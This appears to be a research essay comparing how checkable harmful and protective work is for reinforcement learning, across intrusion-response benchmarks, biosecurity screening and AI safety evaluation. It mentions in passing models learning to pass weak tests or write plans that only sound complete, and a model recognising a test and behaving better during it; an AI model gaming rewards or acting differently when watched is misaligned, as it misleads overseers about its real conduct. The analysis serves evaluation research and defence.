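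Many developers don't have such checks. According to *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of RL rewards, tests that run the code are often unavailable or weak for security repairs. Some projects therefore reward a patch for resembling a known repair, and others train a model to grade patches. *A Survey of LLM-based Automated Program Repair* (2025) adds that running tests for every training update takes a lot of compute and that models can learn to pass weak tests.

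Rewarding patches for resembling the known repair avoids running the program but rejects many good patches. Shi and colleagues found that successful agents often fixed the same cause in a different place from the developers, and concluded that grading by similarity would reject most legitimate repairs. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) tries to reduce this problem by rewarding patches that have the same meaning as the known repair, even if the code looks different. Since rejecting a good patch does less harm in training than accepting a bad one, this kind of reward might still be safer than the PoC alone.

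## Detecting intrusions and responding to them

A maintainer who repairs a known flaw can test the fix by rerunning the attack. But people defending a live network often don't know whether anyone has attacked it, so researchers mostly test AI defenders on staged attacks.

### The job and what could score it

Security software raises alerts about suspicious events, and analysts decide which alerts deserve attention. They also search logs for intruders who set off no alert. When they find an intruder, they work out how the attack happened, contain the damage and remove whatever the attacker left behind. Afterwards they may write a rule so that the software detects the same method next time.

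| Step | What could score it | What the score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sort alerts | Replayed logs with labelled attacks | Alerts that look different in another network |
| Hunt through logs | A list of the staged attacker's actions | Methods that nobody staged |
| Reconstruct an intrusion | Questions with known answers, or a checklist of facts | Lucky guesses |
| Contain it and clean up | Carrying out the plan on a copy of the system, then testing it | Hidden access that the tests don't cover |
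| Write a detection rule | Running the rule on logs of attacks and ordinary activity | A variation on the attack |

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) replayed public logs through ordinary detection software and matched the resulting alerts to known attacks. Of the 1,247 alerts in its test sample, 433 came from a rule that reports successful logins to a mail server, and 275 came from a generic rule. All 708 of these alerts were harmless, so a model trained on such a sample could sort more than half of the alerts correctly just by learning to ignore two rules. But in a real network, an intruder with a stolen password might set off the same login rule.

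*CTI-REALM* (2026) provides a similar setting for writing detection rules. Agents can search logs that mix simulated attacks with ordinary activity.

### Hunting and investigating

Benchmarks for this work differ in how much help they give agents. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gives them raw Windows logs with no hint of what to look for. *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026) simulates whole companies and gives agents one alert to start from. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) asks specific questions about staged attacks.

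| Benchmark | Material | Verifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Defense Benchmark | 106 attack procedures; 75,000–135,000 log records per task | Times of malicious events, derived from detection rules | Claude Opus 4.6, the best of five models, flagged 3.8% of malicious events |
| LEGION | 74 attack scenarios in simulated companies with 600,000 or more events | Text matching for the attacker's web, network and email addresses; a language model for other findings | GPT-5.5 agents found 82–88% of the addresses, and 61–72% of those they reported were correct |
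| ExCyTIn-Bench | 589 test questions about eight attacks | Known answers, with partial credit | Claude Opus 4.5, the best model, scored 0.606 out of 1 |

The first two results are hard to compare because the tests differed. The agents in LEGION came across 89–97% of the attack events, but they were given an alert to start from, and an event counted as soon as it appeared in their searches. Chona and colleagues' agents had no starting alert and had to flag each event's exact time. The models differed too, so the results don't show how much the alert helped.

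Simbian, the security vendor behind Cyber Defense Benchmark, has also publicised a score of 46% for Claude Opus 4.6. According to a press release carried by CIO Influence, this is the share of evidence found for each tactic, such as stealing passwords or moving between machines, averaged across tactics. A tactic with a few events therefore counts as much as one with thousands. The pass mark was 50% on every tactic, and Opus 4.6 reached it on 5 of 13. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models* quotes Simbian's chief executive, who co-wrote the paper, as saying that defence is "very different from and harder than offense". The benchmark has no attack tasks, so its results can't support that comparison.

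Amouyal and colleagues, who work for the vendor Legion Security, planted harmless events that looked suspicious, such as logins by employees who were travelling. Tripling the number of decoys lowered one type of agent's precision only from 0.69 to 0.67. The agents had more trouble with attacks in which every action was permitted. When a departing employee downloaded large numbers of files, the agents reached only 52–72% of the expected conclusions. This supports an objection posted under Epp's essay by a reader named Matthias, who argued that attackers who use valid accounts and approved tools break no rule, so a check for broken rules will miss them.

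LEGION picks new victims and attacker addresses for every run, so a developer could use it to generate many training tasks with known answers. Chona and colleagues also packaged their benchmark as an RL environment. Wu and colleagues designed their partial credit with RL in mind. An agent earns 1 point for the right answer. For a wrong answer, it earns 0.4 if the answer contains the result of the step just before the solution, or 0.16 if it contains the result of the step before that.

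The questions in ExCyTIn-Bench come from alerts that security software had already raised, which makes the answers reliable but leaves out anything the software missed. The alerts also help agents a great deal. GPT-4o scored 0.459 with the alerts alone, 0.260 with alerts and raw logs, and 0.213 with the raw logs alone. A model trained on these questions would get good practice at following up alerts but less at finding an intruder who sets off none.

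Wu and colleagues also measured how much agents gain from retrying after the verifier rejects an answer. With one set of instructions, GPT-4o scored 0.354 with one attempt and 0.563 with the best of up to three. Developers can check answers against a key in this way during training, but a defender investigating a real intrusion has no key.

### Cleaning up a compromised server

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could find everything an intruder had left behind and plan its removal. The researchers broke into ten cloud servers and saved copies of their disks. Only 30–40% of the attack steps set off alerts, and the rest left traces in files and settings. Each agent received a disk copy, the alerts and the results of security scans, and had to write reports and a repair plan.

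Security experts divided the work into 280 checkpoints. Three language models graded each checkpoint, and the team averaged their scores. A report could earn up to 3 points for detection (finding the problem, giving evidence and identifying its cause) and up to 2 for planning (proposing the right action and removing the problem completely).

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest averages, 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning. These cover only nine servers, because the model refused to work on the one infected with a self-spreading program. All 23 models scored lower on planning than on detection, and GPT-5.5 had the largest gap, with 70.7% for detection and 36.0% for planning. Agents often proposed stopping a malicious process but not replacing the stolen passwords or checking that the server still worked.

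The models still did much better than the older software that Wang and colleagues used for comparison. A commercial scanner scored 2.1% on detecting the hidden changes that let an attacker keep access after a restart or clean-up, while the models averaged 58.8%.

The language-model judges seem good enough for measuring these skills. Any two judges gave the same score on 72–75% of checkpoints, and on a sample, the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.96 with a human expert's. They could be less reliable as a reward, because a model in training might learn to write plans that only sound complete. A stronger verifier would carry out the plan on a copy of the server, restart the copy, and check that the intruder is gone and the services work. These two checks, which CWE-bench also applies to patches, would not depend on how well the agent writes.

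Wang and colleagues also gave some agents general instructions developed by incident-response staff, without information about the particular attacks. GPT-5.4's planning score on one server rose from 26% to 83%. The instructions included report templates, so some of the gain may come from covering more of what the judges were looking for. But a gain this large suggests that the model already had much of the necessary skill and used it inconsistently. RL has often reduced this kind of weakness in other tasks.

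### The same models in attack and defence

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on both attack and defence with the same agent software. The attack tasks came from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles in which the agent must find a secret text. The defence tasks came from BOTS v1, a public training exercise by the software company Splunk. Agents searched a fictional company's logs to answer 31 questions about two attacks.

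| Model | Attack (Cybench) | Defence (BOTS v1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 93.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 86.3% | 87.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86.4% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 29.1% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, first test | 9.4% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, later test | 87.2% | 78.8% |

Neither skill is consistently ahead, and the percentages can't be compared directly because the tasks are so different. Safety refusals also distort the attack scores. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 91% of the attack attempts in the first test. Its score rose after OpenAI verified the researchers' account, though other things may have changed between the tests.

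The defence scores are probably too high. When Kassianik and colleagues removed the logs and all other tools, Claude Opus 4.8 still earned 50.0% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 54.9%. The exercise dates from 2017, so the models may have seen its answers in their training data. The comparison also can't test the verifiability asymmetry, because both sets of tasks have short, known answers that a program can check.

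Raising the spending limit per task improved some models' attack scores more than their defence scores. Allowing Claude Opus 4.8 to spend more than $0.80 per task raised its attack score by 18.8 percentage points and its defence score by 2.6. GPT-5.5 instead gained more in defence (6.9 points) than in attack (2.6). Opus 4.8 had already reached 91.3% in defence under the lower limit, which left it little room to improve.

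### Reinforcement learning in simulated networks

Other researchers train non-language neural networks to defend simulated computer networks without human help. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 25 experts, describes the usual set-up. At each step, the defending agent receives limited information about the machines, such as whether software has detected a break-in on each one. It then chooses an action, such as scanning the network or restoring a machine to a clean state. The simulated attacker usually follows a fixed strategy, and some simulators also include ordinary users.

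Researchers normally build the reward by hand. In one example from Hicks and colleagues, the agent loses 2 points when an attacker compromises a machine, loses 1 point for restoring a machine, and gains 0.1 for doing nothing. Such a reward is called "dense" because the agent gets feedback at almost every step. Under this scoring, one break-in is as bad as two restorations, which may not be true for the organisation that owns the network.

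*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) compared dense rewards with "sparse" ones, which depend only on whether the network is in a very good or very bad state. The researchers used two simulators, Yawning Titan, with networks of 2 to 50 machines, and MiniCAGE, with 13 machines in three sections. They trained 25 agents for each reward and configuration, and tested each agent 1,000 times.

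They scored every agent by how many machines were compromised, whatever reward it had trained on, so lower scores are better. They also counted machines that the attacker compromised and the defender restored within a single step, which the usual scores miss.

| Reward during training | Yawning Titan, average | MiniCAGE, average | MiniCAGE, worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 while the network is secure | 2.69 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
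| +1 while secure, −1 for the worst outcome | 2.00 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| −1 for the worst outcome only | 10.29 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Dense reward with penalties for actions | 6.21 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

In Yawning Titan, the two rewards for keeping the network secure clearly produced the best defenders, and training with them was steadier. They worked because each test began with a secure network, so the agents started earning rewards straight away. Punishing only the worst outcome worked badly, partly because a defender reaches that outcome less often as it improves and then has little left to learn from. Wei listed graded rewards among the things that make a task easy to train, but here agents learned more from a simple check of the real goal than from a detailed score that represented the goal badly.

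The MiniCAGE results are more mixed than the paper's summary, which says sparse rewards give more reliable training and lower-risk agents. Agents trained on the sparse reward for a secure network had the best average result, but their worst cases were worse than with the dense reward and their results varied more between training runs. Under the sparse reward, the attacker disrupted the network's most important server 0.28 times per test, compared with 0.03 under the dense reward, but gained high-level access in the server section 0.33 times, compared with 8.12. An organisation that can't tolerate any interruption to its most important server might prefer the agent trained on the dense reward.

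Inside a simulator, protective work can have a fast and exact verifier, because the program tracks which machines the attacker controls. A real defender doesn't have this information, and Bates and colleagues note that their own score depends on it. It is hard to make the simulation realistic enough for the skill to carry over. In Yawning Titan, even the order of turns affected the results. With the most successful reward, the average number of compromised machines was 0.9 when the attacker always moved first, but 4.5 when the order was random. Training against an attacker that also learns might make defenders more adaptable.

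Many published results in this field are hard to trust. McFadden, Foley and colleagues, in *The Pitfalls of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity*, reviewed 66 papers for 11 kinds of methodological mistake. They found at least two in every paper and an average of 5.8, counting partial cases. Thirty-nine papers described the training task incompletely, and 23 used a task that was at least partly a poor model of the security problem. They give the example of a defender that earns a high reward by locking every account, which shuts out legitimate users as well as the attacker.

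The review doesn't show that defence research is worse than attack research, because it covers both and only seven of its papers are about autonomous network defence. Bates and Hicks also co-wrote the review, so their agreement that evaluation is poor is not independent support.

### Protective tasks with exact answers

Some defensive work already has good verifiers. Analysts sort information about threats into standard categories so that they can share it and their software can use it. *Minerva* (Alam, Piplai and colleagues, 2026) turned 16 tasks of this kind into RL training, with 32,000 examples. In one task, the model reads a description of a flaw that lets a program write outside its allotted memory, then gives the standard code for that type of weakness. In others, it rates a flaw's severity or matches an attacker's behaviour to suitable countermeasures.

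A program compares each answer with public databases, so no human or language model has to judge it. The program requires an exact match where there is one right code, and gives partial credit when the answer is a list or the model picks a closely related category.

Rewards were still scarce on hard questions because there are 944 codes for types of weakness, many of them rare. When none of the model's eight attempts earned full marks, Alam and colleagues often gave an earlier version of it the correct answer and had it write a short explanation. They kept the explanations that passed their checks and trained the model to produce them without seeing the answer. Scores rose by an average of 15.8 percentage points across four models and 12 tests. Ordinary GRPO accounted for about 11.5 of these points and the added explanations for the other 4.3.

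This is a clear counterexample to the idea that RL with exact checks suits only attackers. But these tasks cover a narrow, largely clerical part of defence. They begin after someone has found the flaw or described the attack, and they don't require the model to search a network, decide whether an intruder is present or remove one. The answers are easy to check because experts spent years building the databases. Defenders could make more of their work checkable in the same way, but only for questions that someone has already answered.

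### Sec-Gemini and Project Ire

Epp's strongest example of how verifiers can help defenders is a comparison of two AI systems. By his account, Google's Sec-Gemini reaches about 12% precision when analysing timelines of suspected intrusions. He reports 98% precision and 83% recall for Microsoft's Project Ire, which classifies Windows drivers (programs that let the operating system control hardware) as malicious or benign. Project Ire can run a file in isolation and analyse its code, and a second agent checks each claim against the evidence. Epp says the models are of similar quality and attributes the difference in results to the verifier.

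The tasks are too different to support that conclusion. A driver is a single file that an agent can take apart and run. A timeline combines events from many programs and people, and an event may look suspicious only in light of another from days earlier. Project Ire's task would probably be easier even without its second agent.

Precision also depends on how common malicious items are, and Epp doesn't give that share for either test. If half the drivers were malicious, Project Ire's figures would imply that it wrongly flagged 1.7% of the harmless ones. With the same error rates, its precision would fall to 33% if 1 driver in 100 were malicious, and to 12% if 1 in 360 were. The difference in precision between the systems could therefore come entirely from the share of malicious items in each test.

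Even a fair comparison would reveal little about training, because Project Ire's checks help it while it works, whereas the verifier in RL determines what a model learns. To measure the value of the checks, researchers would have to run one system on the same files with and without them. Amouyal and colleagues did something similar with ordinary analysis tools. When they removed the tools that pick out suspicious users and processes, precision rose slightly for two types of agent, from 0.64 to 0.69 for one and from 0.69 to 0.72 for the other. Unlike Project Ire's second agent, those tools don't check an agent's conclusions, but the result shows that more security tools don't necessarily make an agent's reports more accurate.

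## Biology, where experiments are the check

A program can test an exploit or a patch within minutes, but biologists still need experiments to find out whether a vaccine will protect people, and the most informative experiments are slow and expensive. This limits how much protective work developers can train AI systems to do. It also limits harmful work, because anyone trying to design a dangerous organism would need experiments to learn whether the design works.

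### From answer keys to clinical trials

The table lists the main checks in biology, from cheapest to most expensive. The times for laboratory tests come from *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026), and the other times are rough estimates.

| Check | Time for one result | Protective work it can score | What a pass can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
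| Answer key | Under a second | Questions about disease; spotting known dangerous DNA | A lucky guess, or a mistake in the key |
| Computer prediction | Seconds to hours | Early choices among antibody or drug designs | The real molecule behaves differently |
| Automated laboratory test | About 10 days for short DNA molecules, 3–6 weeks for proteins | Whether a design sticks to its target | It sticks to other things too, or fails in the body |
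| Animal study | Weeks to months | Whether a vaccine protects an animal | People respond differently |
| Clinical trial | Usually years | Whether a product is safe and effective in people | Rare side effects |

Answer keys and computer predictions are fast enough for RL, but they are also the furthest from the real goal. Even a molecule that binds to a virus in a test tube may break down in the blood, and a vaccine that protects mice may not protect people. The fast checks mostly help researchers decide which designs are worth an expensive experiment.

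### Reinforcement learning on known results

Published research is a large source of questions with checkable answers. In *BioAlchemy*, Hsu, Gökdemir and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn 77,700 papers into 345,000 questions, most of them multiple-choice, that a program can mark by exact match. RL on these questions improved an 8-billion-parameter model by 9.12% on biology benchmarks. The team writes that reasoning models have had less impact on biology than on maths and programming, partly because good questions are lacking. For example, computational biology accounts for 45% of recent biology papers but under 1% of the biology questions in one widely used training set.

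Multiple-choice questions are a weak verifier because a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. The answers also come from finished research, so a high score doesn't show that a model can predict the result of a new experiment.

In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models*, Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well training carries over to unfamiliar biology. They trained more than 100 small models on three tasks: working out how a genetic variant leads to a disease, choosing a target for a drug, and predicting what a protein does. The hardest tests covered whole molecular networks, one disease and two species that they had left out of the training data.

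Supervised training on worked examples soon stopped helping with unfamiliar questions. One model's accuracy on familiar DNA questions rose from 0.68 to 0.90, but its accuracy on unfamiliar ones peaked at about 0.73 and then fell back to 0.68. RL after supervised training raised accuracy on unfamiliar DNA questions by about 0.05. On unfamiliar proteins, the larger model gained about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, though this figure comes from a single training run. Most of the improvement came early in RL. The gains are modest, but the tasks are useful for medicine, and the results show that RLVR can improve protective skills where answers already exist.

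Recorded experiments can also serve as the answer key. In one task from *PertMind* (2026), a model predicts whether a change to a cell will raise a gene's activity, lower it or leave it the same, and its reward depends on the recorded result. If nobody has done the experiment, a developer can use another model's prediction instead. *Knowledge Graphs and Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes rBio, a system that learned from "virtual cell" models, which predict how cells respond. A model trained this way can also learn the virtual cell's mistakes. The same paper describes RL for biology as still in its early stages.

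Some chemistry checks are exact, but a molecule can pass them all and still be useless as a medicine. *Adopting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Molecular Generation* (2026), for example, rewards a model when free chemistry software confirms that a proposed molecule is valid, resembles a given molecule closely enough, or scores at least 0.9 on a formula for how drug-like it is.

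### Putting the laboratory in the loop

Cutts and his colleagues, most of them at Google, gave AI agents laboratory results to learn from. The agents designed aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold into a shape that sticks to a particular protein. Aptamers are quick to test because a company can make the strand directly, whereas a protein has to be grown in cells and purified first. In each round, the agents proposed about 1,000 strands, and the laboratory mixed them with the target protein and used DNA sequencing to see which ones had stuck. A round took about ten days and cost up to $3 per strand.

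The table shows the share of new designs that stuck to each of two proteins, after the researchers corrected for strands that stuck to the laboratory equipment.

| Target protein | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrombin | 0% | 26.0% | 42.1% |
| Myoglobin | 10.2% | 3.7% | 33.5% |

The fall in myoglobin's second round shows how a crude check can mislead. Without the correction, the share of strands that seemed to stick well almost doubled, from 6.5% to 12.4%. But the agents had filled the pool with a type of strand that sticks to many things, and 81% of the binders in a follow-up comparison also stuck to other proteins. An agent rewarded on the uncorrected figure would have produced more of these strands, but these agents found the problem in the data and switched to other shapes for the third round.

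The laboratory results may not explain the whole improvement. The team replaced its general AI system with a more specialised one after the first round, and thrombin's score of zero came from a design fault that the agents later fixed. The designs also bound fairly weakly. Completely new strands for thrombin needed a concentration at least seven times higher to bind than the agents' improved versions of published strands.

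Computer predictions could not have replaced the laboratory here. Cutts and colleagues checked whether 12 measures from existing software could pick out the DNA strands that stuck to myoglobin. They scored each measure by how often it ranked a real binder above a non-binder, so guessing would score 0.5. Ten scored between 0.36 and 0.52. The best two reached 0.73 and 0.76, but they only estimate how well the DNA folds and ignore the protein. Most of these measures, if used as a reward, would have taught a model almost nothing about binding.

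The agents improved by analysing results and changing their designs, which takes far fewer checks than RL. One training step in Xiaomi's run required about 25 times as many checks as one of these laboratory rounds. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) tested this approach on experiments that switch genes off to find the important ones. Language models from several families chose better genes when given earlier results, but a specialised model called AssayFormer gained much more from the same feedback.

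Laboratory instruments can also check each step of an experiment. In *LabApprentice* (2026), an agent that controls a robot records what it has just done, and scales, cameras or a hot plate's display show whether that record is correct. These checks give the agent quick feedback on laboratory technique, a dual-use skill, but don't show whether the final product is any good.

### Designing proteins that grip a target

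Proteins are slower to test than aptamers, but computers predict their behaviour much better. *SeedProteo* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, reports that 70–80% of its designs bound to their targets in laboratory tests, though it tested only two targets, both of interest for medicine. At that success rate, a team needs to make only a few designs to get one that binds.

Many comparisons of protein design methods rely on computer checks. *ProteoCraft* (2026) generated 210 designs with each method and counted how many received high confidence scores from ESMFold2, a program that predicts protein structures. Such a check would take little enough computing power to use in RL, but it would be open to reward hacking. According to Cutts and colleagues, predictors perform well on rigid proteins with familiar binding sites but poorly on unfamiliar targets and the flexible loops in antibodies.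 Antibody design therefore still depends more on laboratory experiments.

Proteins that bind viruses have clear protective uses. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* points out that they could capture a virus so that a test can detect it, or form the basis of a treatment, and that researchers have already designed some for influenza and SARS-CoV-2. Defenders can check such designs with experiments, which are slower than software checks but reliable enough to guide a search.

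### Screening DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the DNA of controlled pathogens and toxins. The correct answers for this task come from official lists. In *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (2025), Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues tested six screening tools on 499 fragments from regulated organisms and 500 harmless ones. Every tool caught at least 95% of the dangerous fragments and classified at least 97% of all fragments correctly. A majority vote of the six tools classified every fragment correctly.

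NIST had tried to include only clear cases, so these scores show that the tools meet a basic standard but don't measure how well they handle real orders. The tools wrongly flagged harmless fragments 33 times in 3,000 checks, or 1.1%. If 1 order in 1,000 were of concern, that rate would produce about 11 false alarms for every real one, and staff would have to investigate them all. Most of the disagreements came from different definitions of a dangerous sequence. One tool's false alarms fell after its developers worked with others on common definitions, so agreeing on which sequences count as dangerous can improve a detector.

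The lists work less well for proteins that have no close natural relative. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, which describes a free screening service, predicts that advances in protein design will gradually weaken screening. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes tools that predict what a sequence does, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. But such tools need examples with known answers, and nobody can safely make large numbers of possibly dangerous proteins just to label them, so defenders lack an easy check for the same reason that attackers do.

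### Finding new pathogens in sequencing data

Researchers can look for outbreaks by sequencing all the genetic material in a sample of wastewater, air or human tissue. To test a detector, they can add a known organism to a real sample or computer-generated sequences to real data. Because they know exactly what they added, they can score the detector's results against it.

The Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO), a pandemic early-warning project, looks for places where somebody has inserted new material into a virus's genome. For *Testing genetic engineering detection with spike ins*, NAO's partners added engineered virus particles to three wastewater samples and left a fourth unchanged. The software flagged 85% of the sequence fragments that contained an insertion point, compared with 71% in earlier simulations, so the simulations had been a fairly good guide to real samples. However, the published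 counts cover only fragments from the added viruses, so they don't show how often the software flags ordinary wastewater.

In *Experimental and computational insights for broad, metagenomic next-generation sequencing-based biodetection*, Mallek, Mannion and colleagues (2026) found that false alarms were the main problem. They added simulated DNA fragments from a target bacterium and a close relative to real sequencing data from outdoor air. The software found more than 90% of the target's fragments in every test. But when the relative was much more common than the target, fewer than a quarter of the fragments the software assigned to the target were actually from the target. Searching only for DNA unique to the target reduced these errors, though it could miss small amounts. Mallek and colleagues note that an unreliable alert may justify a second test, but not a quarantine.

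Established tests can be used to check whether a new method detects real infections. *Evaluation of shotgun metagenomics as a diagnostic tool for infectious gastroenteritis* compared sequencing with PCR, the standard laboratory test for a known pathogen. Sequencing detected all the pathogens in the study, but it was less sensitive than PCR and cost more. In *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States*, Justen, Rushford and colleagues (2026) collected 1,206 samples from 27 sites serving 13 million people. Their measurements of COVID-19, influenza and another respiratory virus followed the trends in PCR tests and clinical cases.

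No such comparison exists for a pathogen that nobody has identified. Even a correct alert may not mean danger. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* describes how the network behind those samples detected a genetically engineered virus sequence, which turned out to come from harmless vaccine research nearby. A developer could use a good verifier to train a model to find inserted genes, but deciding whether a find is a threat takes an investigation.

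### Why harmful designs are hard to check

Someone who writes an exploit can test it without risk on a private computer, but the traits that make a disease dangerous can't be tested that way. How easily an infection spreads, for instance, depends on whole bodies and on how people behave, which answer keys and structure predictions capture poorly. Experiments would be slow and could infect the people doing them. They would also be illegal in most countries, since the Biological Weapons Convention requires its members to prohibit the development of biological weapons. An AI developer therefore has no quick, reliable reward for the most harmful skills in biology.

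Even simpler questions take a lot of laboratory work. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used safe proteins as stand-ins to examine whether AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software would miss them. The redesigned proteins often looked right in structure predictions but didn't necessarily work, so predictions alone could not show which designs worked. The researchers concluded that the tools of the time could not reliably keep a protein working while avoiding detection, and that finding this out took considerable time, skill and money.

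Researchers can test the most ambitious designs when the designs are harmless to people. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the US think tank CSIS, describes a 2026 project in which AI models wrote complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. The researchers made and tested nearly 300 of them, and 16 (about 5%) worked. The project needed experts, specially trained models and extensive laboratory screening.

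Misuse is possible even without an easy way to check results. An attacker doesn't have to prove that anything is safe, can accept many failures, and may not need a new design, because the effects of natural pathogens are already known. General laboratory knowledge could also help an attacker, and developers can train models in it using ordinary answer keys.

### Knowledge tests and real ability

Models do well on biology questions, but correct answers may not help much in the laboratory. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The success rates would differ by a smaller factor. If 20% had succeeded without the model, for example, 54% would have succeeded with it, which would still be a large effect on written work.

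In a separate trial, however, 153 people did practical laboratory work with or without AI help, and the AI had no significant effect on whether they completed the series of tasks. The trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit, and it used models from mid-2025, which are far weaker than those available now. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, are more worried and argue that models could already guide a motivated person. They call for tests of each step such a person would need to complete.

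*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) tests whether language models can use protein-design software, a skill that falls between answering questions and doing laboratory work. It concludes that leading models can make such software easier to use by finding information, choosing tools and running them. This helps both vaccine researchers and potential attackers, but they still need a laboratory to find out whether a design works.

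Governments and companies can influence which skills have checkable answers. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra, of the research organisation RAND, proposes large projects to produce data for curing diseases, with only legitimate scientists allowed to access the data most open to misuse. Recorded experiments can be used to check a model's answers, so this policy would provide better checks for training protective skills while keeping the most dangerous checks out of general use.

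### Trials, factories and delivery

AI can shorten the design of a vaccine, but design is already one of the quickest steps. According to the defence magazine War on the Rocks (2026), scientists can design an mRNA countermeasure within hours of sequencing a pathogen's genome. People still have to detect the outbreak, test the vaccine in trials and deliver it. The trials have to show that the vaccine works and that it doesn't harm healthy people, which is close to a claim about everyone who receives it. Even with the advantage of trials during a major outbreak, the Ebola vaccine Ervebo took about five years to go from the first trials in people to US approval.

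Other disadvantages for defenders would exist even if AI didn't. RAND listed several in *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025), which Stephen Turner summarises in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*:

- Pathogens can spread faster than people can develop, test and distribute a vaccine.
- Making a pathogen costs far less than making billions of vaccine doses and keeping stockpiles.
- Attackers can choose one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, or a variant, while defenders have to prepare for all of them.
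- Attackers can fail repeatedly and try again, while one failure by defenders could be catastrophic.

RAND found one advantage for defenders, who have more money, better laboratories and open access to science. It warned that this advantage may shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who also sees "an asymmetry between attack and defense in biology" but thinks technology could shift it towards defence.

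As in computer security, though, defenders can limit the damage from an attack they fail to prevent. RAND itself recommends measures that work against many pathogens at once, such as disinfecting air and surfaces. These measures are also easier to check, because an engineer can measure how quickly a device removes a harmless test microbe from a room without knowing which pathogen will come next.

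Biology therefore gives little support to the claim that harmful tasks have better verifiers than protective ones. Defenders can quickly score attempts to screen for known sequences or detect known organisms, and they can test within weeks whether a protein binds its target. The most dangerous traits have no comparable check. RL could speed up the search for candidate vaccines and treatments, but trials, manufacture and delivery will largely determine how soon they protect anyone.

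## Safety evaluation and alignment research

AI systems are much easier to test than vaccines, because researchers can copy a model and run it through thousands of situations in a day without putting anyone at risk. But researchers also want to know how the model will behave in situations they haven't tried, and they can't find that out with a quick test. Some therefore worry that AI will speed up research on making models more capable before it speeds up research on making them safe.

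### Three kinds of safety work

Developers test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and for bad conduct, such as deceiving users. Alignment researchers look for ways to make models behave as their developers intend.

| Work | What counts as success | Who can check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Finding the most that the model can do | Anyone with full access to the model and hard enough tasks | Abilities that the testers failed to bring out |
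| Testing for bad conduct | Finding the situations in which the model misbehaves | Anyone who can run it in many realistic situations | Misconduct that happens only outside tests |
| Alignment research | The model behaves as intended, even in new situations | Automatic tests for known faults, experts for the rest | Faults that nobody has a test for |

In ability testing, a positive result is easier to trust than a negative one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the GPT-5.6 models as "High capability" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but places them below that level in AI self-improvement. A model that builds a working exploit has proved it has that ability, but one that fails at AI research may only have had poor tools or too little time.

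Conduct tests have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes an automated audit that tests each model in thousands of simulated scenarios. Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far, though Anthropic admits that its testing has limits. A clean record covers only the scenarios tested. Unlike an ordinary program, a model may also recognise a test and behave better during it.

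Outsiders can check these results only with the developer's help, and few can repeat a safety test on an unreleased model. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided a version without the usual safeguards and let METR read the model's reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten working days of access, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

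### Why capability research might speed up first

When an AI agent changes how a company trains its models, a program can measure whether the next model trains faster or answers more questions correctly, but it can check the agent's report that the model is safe only by testing for particular kinds of misconduct. This difference could matter because developers can use measurable improvements as rewards to train better AI researchers, and can then leave those researchers to work on measurable problems with little supervision.

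Chen, Wen and Kirchner, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, warn in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that their own field, alignment, may improve more slowly than capability, "where feedback is easier to obtain". They note that some faults may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, so each check would be slow. AISI's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026, adds that faster AI research could outpace the work of measuring risks and testing safeguards.

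Capability research seems to have sped up. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets the same report as showing that Anthropic has passed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration.

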